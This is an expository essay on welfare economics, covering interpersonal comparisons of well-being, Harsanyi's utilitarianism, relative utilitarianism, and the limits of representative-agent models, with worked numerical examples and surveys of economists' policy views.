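Suppose Ana has 10 units of well-being and Ben has 1 in outcome F, while Ana has 5 and Ben has 4 in outcome G. Both are cautious, and would accept 2.5 units for certain instead of an even chance of 10 or 0. The square root of well-being represents that attitude, since the square root of 2.5 is half the square root of 10. The utilities in Harsanyi's formula are then the square roots in the last row of the earlier table. With equal weights, his sum favours G, although F contains more total well-being. A planner who followed it would give extra importance to the worse off, which a utilitarian does not do.

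Greaves replies that this objection assumes a fact that may not exist, and calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". In ordinary talk of well-being, we can say that Ana's life goes better with the clinic than with the park, and better with the park than with the road. But ordinary talk may never have settled whether the first difference is twice as large as the second. If early utilitarians' word "well-being" did not pick out one scale, Harsanyi could use gambles to make it precise without confusing his numbers with some other quantity.

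Her reply is persuasive against critics who offer no other way to measure differences in well-being, but it is weaker against Ng, who does offer one. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng uses the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice, an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. If we could count the noticeable steps from the road to the park and from the park to the clinic, we could check whether Ana's choices among gambles match those counts.

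But the dispute has limited importance for policy, because anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises has to rank outcomes by a weighted sum of these utilities, whatever they measure. If Sen and Weymark are right, the planner has the same ranking but isn't justified in calling it utilitarian. Someone who dislikes the ranking itself has to reject a premise or argue about the weights.

### Fact, value judgment or nonsense

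Comparing one person's gain with another's loss requires a common unit, and Robbins doubted that science could supply one. His short 1938 reply to Harrod's challenge about the Corn Laws included a story about a British official in India who was explaining Bentham's principles to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but could not see how any scientific demonstration would settle the disagreement. He thought governments should usually treat people as if they had equal capacities for satisfaction, and called it morally revolting not to.

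Arrow went further than Robbins in 1951, when he wrote, in a passage that List quotes, that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Robbins's view was that an official who compares two people's satisfaction is making a value judgment, perhaps a good one, but on Arrow's view the comparison is meaningless and so cannot be right or wrong.

Ian Little thought both were mistaken. In 1950 he wrote that such comparisons are "empirical judgments about the real world" and not normally value judgments (quoted on HET Website). For example, we see how people react to losing income and can tell that a dollar means more to a poor man than to a rich one. Little was right about how people use these comparisons. If someone says that Ana's stubbed toe hurts her more than Ben's broken leg hurts him, we think the speaker has misjudged the pain, not that he has unusual ethics.

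The Brahmin is harder to answer, because he can accept everything we observe and still maintain his claim. The Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons concluded that every mind is "inscrutable to every other mind", because one might be a thousand times more sensitive than another. If it were more sensitive to everything in the same proportion, its owner would make exactly the same choices, and nobody could detect the difference.

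Abba Lerner, a socialist economist, argued in 1944 that ignorance of this kind is a reason for equality. Suppose two people share £100. One gets satisfaction equal to the square root of his money and the other gets twice that, but we don't know which is which. An equal split produces a total satisfaction of 21.2. A split of £80 and £20 produces 22.4 if the more sensitive person gets the £80 and 17.9 if the other does. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the unequal split averages 20.1, which is less than the equal split produces. But Lerner assumed that the two satisfactions are comparable and that we only lack the information to compare them, so his argument cannot persuade someone who thinks such comparisons are meaningless. Milton Friedman objected in 1947 that it would also support enormous inequality if we discovered a few people who were much more efficient at turning money into pleasure.

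List supposes that we know all of everyone's preferences, even among gambles, which is far more than anyone knows. This would give each person a cardinal utility, but no common unit for comparing people. He then supposes that we can also measure outward signs of utility, such as facial expressions, heartbeat or brain activity. We still couldn't compare people's utilities without assuming that the same signs indicate the same utility in different people. The Brahmin could accept every measurement and reply that his own smiles indicate ten times as much happiness.

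Harsanyi thought good scientific method entitles us to assume that two people who behave alike in every respect we can observe don't differ in some way we can't. In 1955 he called such a hidden difference a "completely gratuitous hypothesis". List compares this with translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and no evidence about the speaker's behaviour excludes either. Linguists nevertheless choose "rabbit", which is simpler. List concludes that evidence alone doesn't determine comparisons of utility, but we can still make them for good reasons.

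He also distinguishes a lack of evidence from a lack of any fact. Even if we could never find out whose pain is worse, there may still be an answer. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons*, a response to List's paper, stresses this possibility. The difficulty of checking comparisons is therefore not enough to support Arrow's claim that they have no meaning.

We cannot refute the Brahmin by measurement, but he has given no reason for multiplying his own happiness by ten rather than by a tenth. The assumption that similar signs indicate similar feelings is safest for hunger, injury and cold, which people react to in much the same way. It is less safe when one person is stoical and another is expressive, because we must then decide which differences in behaviour reflect differences in feeling.

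### Changing places

Harsanyi compared people by imagining what it would be like to be them. If you have a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, you will probably ask which of your friends would enjoy it most, and you can answer by thinking about each friend's tastes as well as your own.

He built a theory of morality on the same idea. An impartial observer ranks outcomes as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in the society, with that person's circumstances and tastes. If the numbers for outcomes F and G are on a common scale, they average 5.5 in F and 4.5 in G, so she chooses F. (Rawls used a similar thought experiment but expected people to choose by the maximin principle, which leads to G.) But to calculate these averages, the observer must already know whether being Ana with Ana's tastes is better than being Ben with Ben's. Philosophers call preferences between being one person and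 being another, each with their own tastes, extended preferences.

Harsanyi believed that everyone would have the same extended preferences if they knew enough. Differences in taste are caused by people's genes, education and experience, so in principle a single set of psychological laws determines how much satisfaction any person would get from any position. We know these laws poorly and will often make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures, but our judgments are still meaningful. He admitted that an outsider may be unable to settle some cases, such as whether a group that claims to get great joy from a very obscure kind of abstract art really does or is deceiving itself.

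Broome (1998) argues in *Extended preferences* that the attempt to base comparisons on extended preferences fails. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, explain the mistake with his example of Olga, who values learning, and Neil, who values money. Olga knows exactly what made Neil love money, but she still prefers the life of a scholar who loves learning to that of a banker who loves money, even when the descriptions of both lives include the causes of those tastes. Neil prefers the banker's life, so their histories explain their disagreement but do not remove it.

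Greaves and Lederman then show that such disagreements can produce a cycle. In the version below, Olga and Neil could each receive study leave or a cash bonus. Olga prefers the leave and Neil prefers the bonus, but each applies their own values when imagining the other's life.

| | Best life | Second | Third | Worst life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olga's view | Neil with leave | Olga with leave | Olga with a bonus | Neil with a bonus |
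| Neil's view | Olga with a bonus | Neil with a bonus | Neil with leave | Olga with leave |

Olga and Neil agree that Olga with a bonus is better off than Neil with a bonus, and that Neil with leave is better off than Olga with leave. Olga thinks she is better off with leave than with a bonus, and Neil thinks he is better off with a bonus than with leave. If we accept what they agree on and also let each of them judge what is better for themselves, the ranking is circular: Olga with leave is better off than Olga with a bonus, who is better off than Neil with a bonus, who is better off than Neil with leave, who is better off than Olga with leave.

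The natural fix is to require Olga to accept Neil's preferences about his own life when she imagines being him. But according to Greaves and Lederman, anyone who thinks well-being consists in satisfying preferences then has three options, all of which have serious drawbacks.

- They can drop the requirement. Their comparisons will then sometimes count a life as better for Neil although he would rather have another.
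- They can defend it by holding that a rational, informed person always prefers the better life. If rational people still disagree about whether Olga's life or Neil's is better, it follows that neither is, and most comparisons between people disappear.
- They can hold that rational, informed people would never disagree. But then we cannot work out what Olga would rationally prefer until we know which life is better, and her preferences were meant to explain that. It is like explaining why one and one make two by citing the beliefs of someone who gets every sum right.

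Greaves and Lederman think it obvious that five dollars' worth of protection from malaria helps a child more than losing five dollars hurts a comfortable donor. They think a theory of well-being that cannot accommodate such facts is false. Broome similarly concludes that if comparisons between people are possible but preferences cannot supply them, then preferences are not our only information about well-being. A planner who wants a social objective that weighs gains against losses would therefore need something besides the citizens' preferences.

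### Choosing a common scale

One way to avoid this is to give each person's favourite option a score of one and their least favourite a score of zero. Economists call this rule relative utilitarianism. It needs no information about feelings, and it stops anyone from gaining influence by multiplying their own figures. The town's figures already run from 0 to 10 for each resident, so dividing them by ten puts them on this scale, and the road wins with a total of 1.9.

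Suppose that Cy is about to move away and hardly cares what the town builds. If he cares a tenth as much as the table suggests, his utilities on a scale shared with Ana and Ben are 0.6, 0 and 1. The park then has the largest total, 14, followed by the clinic with 10.6 and the road with 10. But the 0–1 rule rescales Cy's slight preferences to count as much as anyone's, so it still chooses the road, which does the least good of the three.

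The rule assumes that a complete swing from worst to best matters equally to Ana and Cy. A defender might deny that we can know how much Cy cares compared with Ana, but then we would have no reason to accept that assumption either. List reports that the philosopher Daniel Hausman thought the 0–1 scale appropriate if utility means the satisfaction of preferences, but denied that this is the kind of utility that utilitarian welfare economics needs.

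The rule's result also depends on which options are listed. Suppose someone proposes an incinerator beside Cy's house. On the scale of the original table, Cy gives it minus 30, while Ana and Ben both give it 5. Cy's range is now four times as wide, so his scores for the other projects move closer together, to 0.9 for the clinic, 0.75 for the park and 1 for the road. The park now wins with 2.15, while the clinic and the road have 1.9 each and the incinerator has 1. Proposing the incinerator changed the town's decision, even though nobody would have built it. The 0–1 rule escapes Arrow's theorem by violating independence, as the Borda count does.

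Relative utilitarianism is easier to defend as a voting procedure. Giving everyone the same range resembles giving everyone one vote, and a town may have good reasons to let Cy vote even if he is leaving. This is a reason to give people equal influence, but not a reason to think the winning project does the most good.

List suggests using fixed points outside the options being compared. We might stipulate that everyone gains equally from moving from destitution to comfort, and measure all other gains against that. Suppose Ana would accept a 1 per cent risk of falling from comfort into destitution to get the clinic instead of the road, while Cy would accept only a 0.1 per cent risk to get the road instead of the park. Then Ana's stake is about ten times Cy's. This method reflects how little Cy cares, and nobody can change the result by proposing an incinerator. But it relies on the initial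 stipulation, which List describes as normative. Ng's noticeable steps need a similar stipulation. If a wine taster can detect finer differences in pleasure than her neighbour can, counting every step equally gives her more weight.

Stigler's idea of a consensus may be more useful for comparing gains and losses than it was for choosing ends. People who disagree about parks and roads may still agree that hunger is about as bad for one person as for another. That agreement would give them a unit for comparing gains, but they would still have to decide whether to add the gains up or give priority to the worst off.

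The unit does not have to be exact, either. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, proposes a model in which some comparisons between people have answers and others do not. Sen had explored a similar idea in 1970. In the town, suppose Ben's and Cy's original numbers share a unit, but nobody knows exactly how Ana's compare with theirs. If one of Ana's units is worth *k* of theirs, the totals are 10*k* + 6 for the clinic, 4*k* + 10 for the park and 19 for the road. The road has the highest total when *k* is below 1.3, and the clinic does when *k* is above 1.3. An official who is confident that Ana's units are worth no more than Ben's can therefore recommend the road without knowing exactly how much hers are worth. If *k* could plausibly be anywhere from a half to two, the totals are not enough to decide between the road and the clinic.

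## The representative agent

An official who can't say how Ana's gains compare with Ben's losses could avoid the question by treating the town as one person. Macroeconomists often do this by replacing a country's households with a representative agent, a single imagined person who receives all the households' income and buys everything they buy. *What is the general Welfare?* (Manski 2025) lists such models, along with compensation tests, among the devices economists have used to avoid dealing with differences between people. The economist Anthony Atkinson called these devices "avoidance strategies".

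Edgeworth wrote of a "representative particular" in 1881, but the device became standard only after Robert Lucas criticised economic forecasting in 1976. Lucas argued that past patterns in total spending are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. Economists therefore wanted models built from people's choices, and a model with one chooser is much easier to solve than a model with millions.

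Economists may use a representative agent to claim that a population's total demand looks like the demand of one consistent person. They may also claim that this imagined person's welfare measures the population's welfare, and so recommend whatever she would prefer. The claim about behaviour can be true even when the claim about welfare is false.

### When a population buys like one person

Suppose poor households spend 80 cents of an extra dollar on food and rich households spend 50 cents. If the government moves $100 from the rich to the poor, the poor buy $80 more food and the rich buy $50 less, so total demand for food rises by $30. Prices and total income have not changed, so a single consumer with that income would buy the same amount of food as before. No such consumer can match the population's demand for food both before and after the transfer.

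In 1953, two years before he exposed the defect in Scitovsky's double test, William Gorman worked out when this problem does not arise. In its usual form, his condition is

*v*<sub>i</sub>(*p*, *m*<sub>i</sub>) = *a*<sub>i</sub>(*p*) + *b*(*p*)*m*<sub>i</sub>,

where *v*<sub>i</sub> is the highest utility that person *i* can reach at prices *p* with income *m*<sub>i</sub>. The term *a*<sub>i</sub> can differ from person to person, but *b* is the same for everyone. By a standard result in consumer theory, the amount of a good that person *i* buys is −(*a*<sub>i</sub>′ + *b*′*m*<sub>i</sub>)/*b*, where the dashes mark rates of change with respect to that good's price. An extra dollar therefore adds −*b*′/*b* to anyone's purchases of the good, whether they are rich or poor.

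People can still have different tastes under this condition. Suppose Ana spends $40 on food plus 30 cents of every dollar she earns, while Ben spends $10 plus 30 cents of every dollar he earns. If Ana earns $100 and Ben earns $400, she spends $70 and he spends $130. If they swap incomes, she spends $160 and he spends $40. The total is $200 both times, so an economist can predict it from their combined income alone.

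The condition is still very demanding. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, explain that it essentially allows only two kinds of population. In one, everybody spends any extra dollar on the same single good. In the other, everybody has the same tastes and divides their budget in the same proportions at every income. Neither fits the evidence on food, which takes a smaller share of the budget as families get richer.

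Economists can relax the condition if they hold the distribution of income fixed. People may then have different tastes, provided that each person divides their budget in proportions that don't depend on their income. But this excludes any policy that changes the distribution. Economists can also construct a representative agent by assuming that people can insure themselves against every risk, but *Lecture 0*, a set of Oxford teaching slides, warns that redistribution may still affect the economy's total output and spending.

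When Gorman's condition does hold, the representative agent can also be used to judge welfare, but even in this most favourable case only as a compensation test. The sum of everyone's utilities then depends only on prices and total income, and can serve as the agent's utility. If it rises, the winners could compensate the losers, and Scitovsky's reversal cannot occur, as long as compensation leaves nobody so poor that the formula stops applying. But a transfer of $100 from a poor household to a rich one leaves the agent's utility unchanged, because a dollar adds the same amount to every household's utility number. Those numbers are ordinal, and the economist chose them to make the formula work, so they do not show that the dollar matters equally to both households.

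### Consistent people, inconsistent totals

It is tempting to think that if every consumer is consistent, their total demand must be too. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed how little of this consistency survives addition. They studied excess demand, the amount of each good that people want beyond what they already own. For textbook consumers, only three general properties carry over from individuals to the total:

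- Small changes in prices produce small changes in excess demand.
- The total value of excess demand is zero, because nobody spends more than they have.
- Only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.

As long as no price is near zero, any pattern with these three properties is the total excess demand of some population of textbook consumers. A population can therefore choose one basket of goods when it could have afforded a second, and later choose the second when it could have afforded the first, which a textbook individual never does. There may also be several sets of prices at which supply equals demand, and an economist then cannot say which set a new policy will lead to.

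A single textbook consumer has none of these problems. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argues that this is why macroeconomists adopted the representative agent. They wanted models that rested on individual choice and gave definite answers, and they saw no other way to get both than to assume that the economy behaves like one individual.

In 1986 Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed that total demand can be just as irregular even if everyone has identical preferences and almost the same income. Differences between people can sometimes do more than similarity to make it regular. Suppose each coffee drinker stops buying abruptly when the price reaches some limit. If everyone has the same limit, total demand collapses at that price, but if their limits differ, it declines smoothly, even though no single drinker behaves that way.

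### Preferring what everyone rejects

Kirman also argues that even if one imagined person's choices match a population's total, a new policy may break the match. His example is margin requirements, which limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. They restrict only some investors, so a representative agent who matched the market before the rule may not match it afterwards.

His most striking objection applies even if the match holds. The representative agent may prefer one situation to another even though every person she represents prefers the other. The economist Michael Jerison gave the first numerical example in 1984, using two people with fixed shares of total income. The invented example below is simpler because it lets the shares change.

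| | Price of a cheese | Ana buys | Ben buys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 4 loaves | 56 loaves, 14 cheeses | 44 loaves | 100 loaves, 14 cheeses |
| April | 2 loaves | 28 loaves, 14 cheeses | 70 loaves | 98 loaves, 14 cheeses |
| May | 2 loaves | 40 loaves, 20 cheeses | 45 loaves | 85 loaves, 20 cheeses |

Ben wants as many items as possible and doesn't care which, so he buys only bread, the cheaper good. He prefers May to March because he has 45 loaves in May and 44 in March. Ana likes a balance of bread and cheese, and we can represent her preferences by multiplying her loaves by her cheeses. She also prefers May, when her score is 800, to March, when it is 784.

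An imagined person who buys the totals prefers March to April, because in March she has two more loaves and the same amount of cheese. She also prefers April to May. April's purchases cost as much as 126 loaves, and at the same prices May's would have cost only 125, so in April she could have bought May's basket and chose not to. If she is consistent, she must therefore prefer March to May, although Ana and Ben both prefer May. Her choices never contradict her ranking, since in May she could not have afforded either of the other baskets.

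The problem comes from April, which is Ben's best month and Ana's worst, and the totals do not show how much Ana lost. A planner who followed the representative agent would therefore refuse to move from March to May, even though the move is a Pareto improvement.

Examples like this show only that such a conflict is possible. But an economist who sees only the totals cannot tell whether it has occurred. Kirman says it is easy to find macroeconomics papers that treat the representative agent's gains as society's gains, though he declines to name any.

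### Averaging patient and impatient people

People also differ in how much they value the future. Suppose the town can hold a small festival now, worth 10 units to each resident, or a larger one next year, worth 13.5. Ana multiplies a benefit by 0.5 for each year she waits, and Ben multiplies it by 0.9. A planner averages their valuations with equal weights. She considers the choice twice, once when the small festival could take place immediately and once when both are a year further away.

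| | Small festival | Large festival, a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Small festival now: Ana | 10 | 6.75 |
| Small festival now: Ben | 10 | 12.15 |
| Small festival now: average | 10 | 9.45 |
| Small festival in a year: Ana | 5 | 3.375 |
| Small festival in a year: Ben | 9 | 10.935 |
| Small festival in a year: average | 7 | 7.155 |

Ana prefers the small festival in both choices, and Ben prefers the large one in both. But the planner prefers the small festival when it is immediate and the large one when both are further away. If the planner chooses a year ahead, she decides to wait for the large festival. When the year has passed, she faces the first choice in the table and holds the small one instead.

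The planner reverses its choice because Ana's valuations shrink faster with delay than Ben's. A benefit ten years away keeps about 35 per cent of its value for Ben but only 0.1 per cent for Ana, so the average of their valuations depends almost entirely on Ben's. The planner is therefore nearly as patient as Ben about the distant future, but gives Ana's impatience full weight in immediate choices.

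Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that this pattern appears whenever a planner with fixed weights averages people who differ only in their patience. If people's yearly discount factors are spread evenly between zero and one, the average weight on a benefit *t* years away is 1/(1 + *t*). Psychologists have reported similar "hyperbolic" discounting in individuals. An economist who fitted a representative agent to people who differ only in their patience could wrongly conclude that they change their minds as benefits come closer.

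Jackson and Yariv also prove a more general result, similar in kind to Arrow's theorem. If a rule for combining utilities respects unanimous preferences and always produces a time-consistent planner, it must follow the discounting of one person, or of people who discount identically. In their laboratory experiments, subjects chose streams of payments for other people whose discount factors differed. Three quarters of the subjects favoured early payments more strongly when those payments were immediate, and fewer than 2 per cent were time consistent.

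Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that the theorem requires the planner both to keep to her plans and to judge the future in the same way whatever the date. She can keep to her plans without being a dictator if she changes the weights over time. In the festival example, she starts with equal weights and multiplies each person's weight by their discount factor every year. After a year, Ana's weight is about 0.36 and Ben's is about 0.64. The large festival is then worth 10.2 on average, against 10 for the small one, so she waits as planned. But Ana now has much less influence than Ben, and will have almost none after ten years.

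Millner and Heal think this can be fair. In their example, twins inherit a fortune at sixty, and a planner gives half to Ada, who is impatient, and half to Bertha, who is patient. Ten years later Ada has spent far more of her share. A planner who still gave the twins equal weight would want to take some of Bertha's savings for Ada, while one who adjusted the weights would leave Bertha's money alone. Leaving it alone seems right, because each twin had her share and used it as she liked. Adjusting the weights is harder to justify in a town where Ana and Ben have to share every festival, because neither has a separate share to spend or save. The planner cannot choose between the two approaches from the twins' preferences alone, so Millner and Heal treat the choice as an ethical one.

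Jackson and Yariv extended their argument beyond patience in 2018. Suppose two people each have well-being equal to the square root of the number of loaves they have. If one has nine loaves and the other has one, their average well-being is 2. If they have five each, it is about 2.24. The average number of loaves is five in both cases, so a representative agent who considers only that average cannot distinguish the two cases. Jackson and Yariv prove that, for private goods such as bread, average utility can be written as such an agent's utility from average consumption only if every person's utility function is a straight line. Each extra loaf must also add the same amount of utility, whoever gets it. Economists rarely assume this, because in most of their models an extra loaf is worth more to a person who has fewer.

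### Assuming that people are alike

If people's tastes hardly differed, these problems might not matter much. Stigler and Gary Becker argued in "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" (1977) that economists can usefully treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which are there every year and are the same to everyone. When two people behave differently, an economist should look for differences in their prices, incomes or past experience before attributing the behavior to different tastes.

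Stigler and Becker considered the example of someone who listens to a lot of music and comes to want more of it, as often happens. This looks like a change in taste, but they suggested that the listener's desire for musical enjoyment stays the same, while practice makes each hour of music more enjoyable. The same enjoyment then takes less time, so the listener seeks more of it. Treating tastes as stable gives economists a reason to look further for causes, since they could explain any behaviour by saying that tastes had changed.

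But similar tastes do not guarantee a representative agent. The households that spend 80 and 50 cents of an extra dollar on food may have the same tastes and differ only in income. Similar tastes do not produce agreement on policy either. The three people who voted on how to divide £90 had identical tastes, since each wanted more money, but their votes still formed a cycle. Stigler argued in 1943 that a society's members agree on what the society should pursue, which is different from each wanting the same things for themselves.

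Arnold Harberger, a colleague of Stigler's at Chicago, asked economists in 1971 to agree on three postulates for applied work:

- The price a buyer is willing to pay for a unit of a good measures its value to the buyer.
- The price at which a seller is willing to supply a unit measures its cost to the seller.
- Economists should normally add up gains and losses without regard to who receives them.

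If a passenger would pay £3 for a bus journey that costs the operator £2 to provide, the journey adds £1 to the total, whether the passenger is a banker or a cleaner. The third postulate makes the distribution of money irrelevant to cost-benefit analysis, just as Gorman's condition makes it irrelevant to the representative agent. Harberger hoped that a professional consensus on these rules would give good economic analysis more influence on policy. But he offered them only as conventions, and a government would still need a reason to weight every pound equally.

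Schliesser places these works in a broader "technocratic" view of politics, which holds that better social science can remove most political disagreement. Friedman applied this view to the minimum wage in 1953 and to inflation and unemployment in his 1976 Nobel lecture. According to Schliesser, once economists assume that a society's members agree on values, they can represent them as a single agent and practise welfare economics as a kind of engineering. Engineers work out how to achieve a goal that someone else has already chosen.

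Schliesser's argument explains the appeal of using a representative agent to judge welfare better than it explains using one to predict demand. If all citizens ranked the possible states of society in the same way, a planner could follow any one citizen's ranking without overruling the rest. But those citizens might still spend their money differently, so their total demand need not match that of any single consumer. Conversely, people who meet Gorman's condition may disagree bitterly about how to divide the national income. Showing that a representative agent fits the spending data therefore does not show that the population agrees on social goals.

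### A device for prediction

Many economists would say that the representative agent is meant for prediction, not for settling such questions. They would call it a good device if it forecasts output and employment well, however unlike a real population it is. Crooked Timber's *A snippet on representative agents* (2009) defends it in this way against critics who blamed it for the failings of macroeconomics, arguing that adding manageable differences between people to a standard model is unlikely to change its predictions radically. Economists who think the standard models work well can therefore keep the representative agent, while critics of those models should look for other faults as well.

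Later work supports this only in part. In 2018 Greg Kaplan, Benjamin Moll and Giovanni Violante published a model in which households differ in wealth and many have little cash. In their model, a cut in interest rates raises spending mainly because people's earnings rise, whereas in the standard representative-agent model it does so mainly because saving becomes less attractive. Total spending may change by a similar amount in both models, but they differ in who benefits.

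When a model with one consumer does not fit the data, it can also be hard to tell whether the theory of how people behave is wrong or whether the mistake was combining them into one person. Kirman gives the example of the permanent income hypothesis, that people base their spending on the income they expect over the long run. Total spending in the United States appeared smoother than it would be if a single person followed this rule, and economists developed increasingly elaborate theories to explain why. Richard Clarida showed in 1991 that total spending can be this smooth when workers and retirees of different ages all follow the rule.

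An economist can often make a single consumer match an economy's totals by giving her strange preferences. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, simulated households that could not fully insure themselves and had to work full time or not at all. To get the same totals from one household, they had to give it tastes that shifted over time, or a utility function that violated the usual assumption that each extra unit adds less than the one before. Such a household may reproduce past data, but its odd preferences are a poor basis for predicting how people would respond to a new policy.

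Even perfect forecasts would not justify using the representative agent to measure welfare. Suppose a recession lowers a country's total income by 2 per cent. That is a minor loss if one person receives all the income. But total income also falls by 2 per cent if everyone earns the same and one worker in 25 loses half their pay, which is a disaster for those workers. Lucas (1987) used a representative consumer to estimate the value of eliminating economic fluctuations, and found that she would give up well under 1 per cent of her consumption to do so. This figure leaves out the unequal losses that make people fear recessions. *We Beg to Differ* (Clement 2009), a report for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, makes the general point that representative agents are useful for some purposes but do not help economists understand distribution.

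### Measuring welfare when people differ

With faster computers, economists can now model many different households at once, but they still have to decide how to judge the results. *Welfare Assessments with Heterogeneous Individuals* (Dávila and Schaab, 2025) starts with a planner who has some view about trade-offs between people, and separates her assessment of a policy into four parts.

| Part of the assessment | Example of a policy that could improve it |
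|---|---|
| Aggregate efficiency | A better harvest gives the town more bread in total |
| Risk sharing | Insurance moves bread to whoever has had bad luck |
| Intertemporal sharing | Loans move bread to people in the years they need it most |
| Redistribution | A tax moves bread from the rich to the poor |

With a single representative agent, only aggregate efficiency remains, because there is nobody to share with. Separating the parts can help people see where they disagree. Two officials who disagree about unemployment insurance, for example, may agree about how well it spreads risk but not about how much the transfer to poorer workers is worth. They still have to choose the planner's view themselves.

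Baqaee and Burstein (2025), in *Aggregate Efficiency with Heterogeneous Agents*, try to measure efficiency on its own by asking how far an economy's consumption possibilities could shrink while keeping everyone at least as well off as under the status quo. If a reform would let the country do this with 97 per cent of what it can now consume, the efficiency gain is 3 per cent. This improves on the representative agent because it takes account of each person's preferences. If both Ana and Ben prefer May to March, for example, moving from March to May cannot count as a loss. But the measure is a quantified version of Kaldor's test, so the objections to that test also apply to it.

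The necessary information is also hard to get. Surveys often record what each household bought at only one set of prices and one income. *Individual Heterogeneity and Average Welfare* (Hausman and Newey, 2016) shows that when people differ in unrestricted ways, such data generally do not determine the average gain or loss from a price change. Different populations can produce the same data, because the survey does not record how any one household would respond to a different price. Hausman and Newey can still find a range that contains the average by assuming limits on how strongly purchases respond to income. A representative agent would give a single figure, but only by assuming away the differences between people that make the average uncertain.

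Other economists try to infer a society's weights from its existing policies. Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues (2024), in *The Welfare of Nations*, model citizens whose political views depend on their life experience, and a planner who combines those views into a social welfare function. They look for the function that would make each country's actual taxes and spending the best choice. In their preliminary results, the French function gives more weight to low-income people than the American one. But like the distributional weights that economists infer from tax schedules, these weights reflect what past governments decided, which need not be what the French value.

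## Who settles the ends: experts, consensus or constitutions

Weights inferred from French taxes show what French governments have done, but not who should decide a government's aims. Economists and philosophers have proposed leaving that decision to experts, public discussion, agreed principles or the consent of everyone affected. Their answers also differ on what counts as success and what happens to people who disagree.

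### Friedman's hope of agreement on facts

In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that most policy disputes, including the one over the minimum wage, come from different predictions about what a policy will do, so who settles the ends matters less than it seems. On this view the public already supplies the ends, and experts can settle most disputes by predicting better. A policy succeeds if it brings about what people already wanted, and people who oppose such a policy have probably misjudged its effects.

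If Friedman was right, economists who agree about a policy's effects should mostly agree about the policy. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998) tested this in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* by surveying specialists at 40 leading American research universities. In the summer of 1996, 65 labour economists and 69 public finance economists replied, 39 and 66 per cent of those approached. Each rated policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favour) and estimated figures relevant to those proposals. They also answered four questions about their values, such as how they weighed efficiency against equity.

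The economists surveyed disagreed widely about policy. Only one of the 13 proposals, a rise of 25 cents a gallon in the gasoline tax, had at least three quarters of respondents on the same side. The standard deviation of opinions on a typical proposal was 28.5 points among the labour economists and 29.3 among the others, about the same as the 28.9 that would result if answers were spread evenly along the whole scale.

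The median labour economist expected a 10 per cent increase in the minimum wage to reduce teenage employment by 1 per cent, and the middle half of the estimates ran from no loss to a loss of 3 per cent. The median opinion on raising it was 50, and the middle half ran from 37 to 76. Across the two surveys, economists' positions on policy were usually more closely related to their values than to their estimates. Fuchs had found something similar in 1996 among 50 health economists. They scored 0.52 on factual questions and 0.77 on policy, on a measure of disagreement that is zero when everyone gives the same answer and one when opinion is evenly split. Their small disagreements about facts seemed to explain none of the larger ones about policy.

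These surveys may understate the influence of predictions. Fuchs and colleagues learned that respondents had interpreted even a question about the wealth of the richest 1 per cent in different ways, and such confusion makes any link between estimates and opinions harder to detect. An economist's stated values may also contain a prediction. If she thinks redistribution wastes a great deal of money, she may say she cares little for equality because it costs so much. Fuchs and colleagues doubted this explanation but found it hard to devise a test to rule it out.

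Estimates did matter in some cases. Economists' views on whether state funding would raise pupils' test scores strongly predicted whether they wanted states to pay for schools. When the labour survey asked for estimates first, respondents were less willing to raise welfare payments to families with children, though the order of the questions did not significantly affect their other opinions.

Friedman's claim therefore explains some disputes among economists, but not their disagreements in general. Economists should be a favourable case for it because they share a training and read the same studies, so if values divide them, better forecasts are unlikely to unite everyone else. According to FEE, an American free-market organisation, Doris Geide-Stevenson and Alvaro La Parra Perez have since surveyed more than 1,400 members of the American Economic Association, using questions from earlier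 surveys. Repeating questions is a good way to track opinion, but a trend alone cannot test Friedman's claim, because economists may change their minds about a policy due to new evidence or new values.

### Knight and discussion among equals

Frank Knight, Stigler's teacher, gave experts no special authority over ends. In a passage that opens a chapter of Buchanan's *The Limits of Liberty*, Knight says that social change must come through "a genuine moral consensus among individuals meeting on a level of genuine equality", and that nobody should treat other people as a potter treats clay. Knight thought that an individual who takes on the job of improving society shows "intellectual and moral conceit".

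In 1943 Stigler supposed that a consensus already existed and that an economist could find it by studying his society. Knight thought people had to create it together through discussion. Suppose Ana moves the park to the top of her list after Ben describes raising children in a flat without a garden. The rankings recorded before they talked would then have been the wrong ones to aggregate, however good the rule. Discussion succeeds when people come to agree without manipulation. Those who still disagree stay in the discussion, because overruling them would treat them as material to be shaped.

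But the town has to spend its money before the financial year ends, and Knight does not say in this passage when people may stop talking and decide. Equality is also hard to achieve. An enslaved man could not discuss slavery with his owner as an equal until someone broke the owner's power, and Knight's remark about conceit seems to condemn the abolitionists who tried to do so.

### Arrow on agreement about values and procedures

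Despite his theorem, Kenneth Arrow took consensus seriously. In the last chapter of the 1951 edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values*, he asked what would follow if people's values were similar, as with single-peaked preferences. He also considered a tradition, including Rousseau and Kant, in which people's interests conflict but their moral judgments agree, or would if they reasoned well. On this view, a vote should ask citizens what is right for everyone, and the problem is to design institutions that draw out this judgment rather than private interest.

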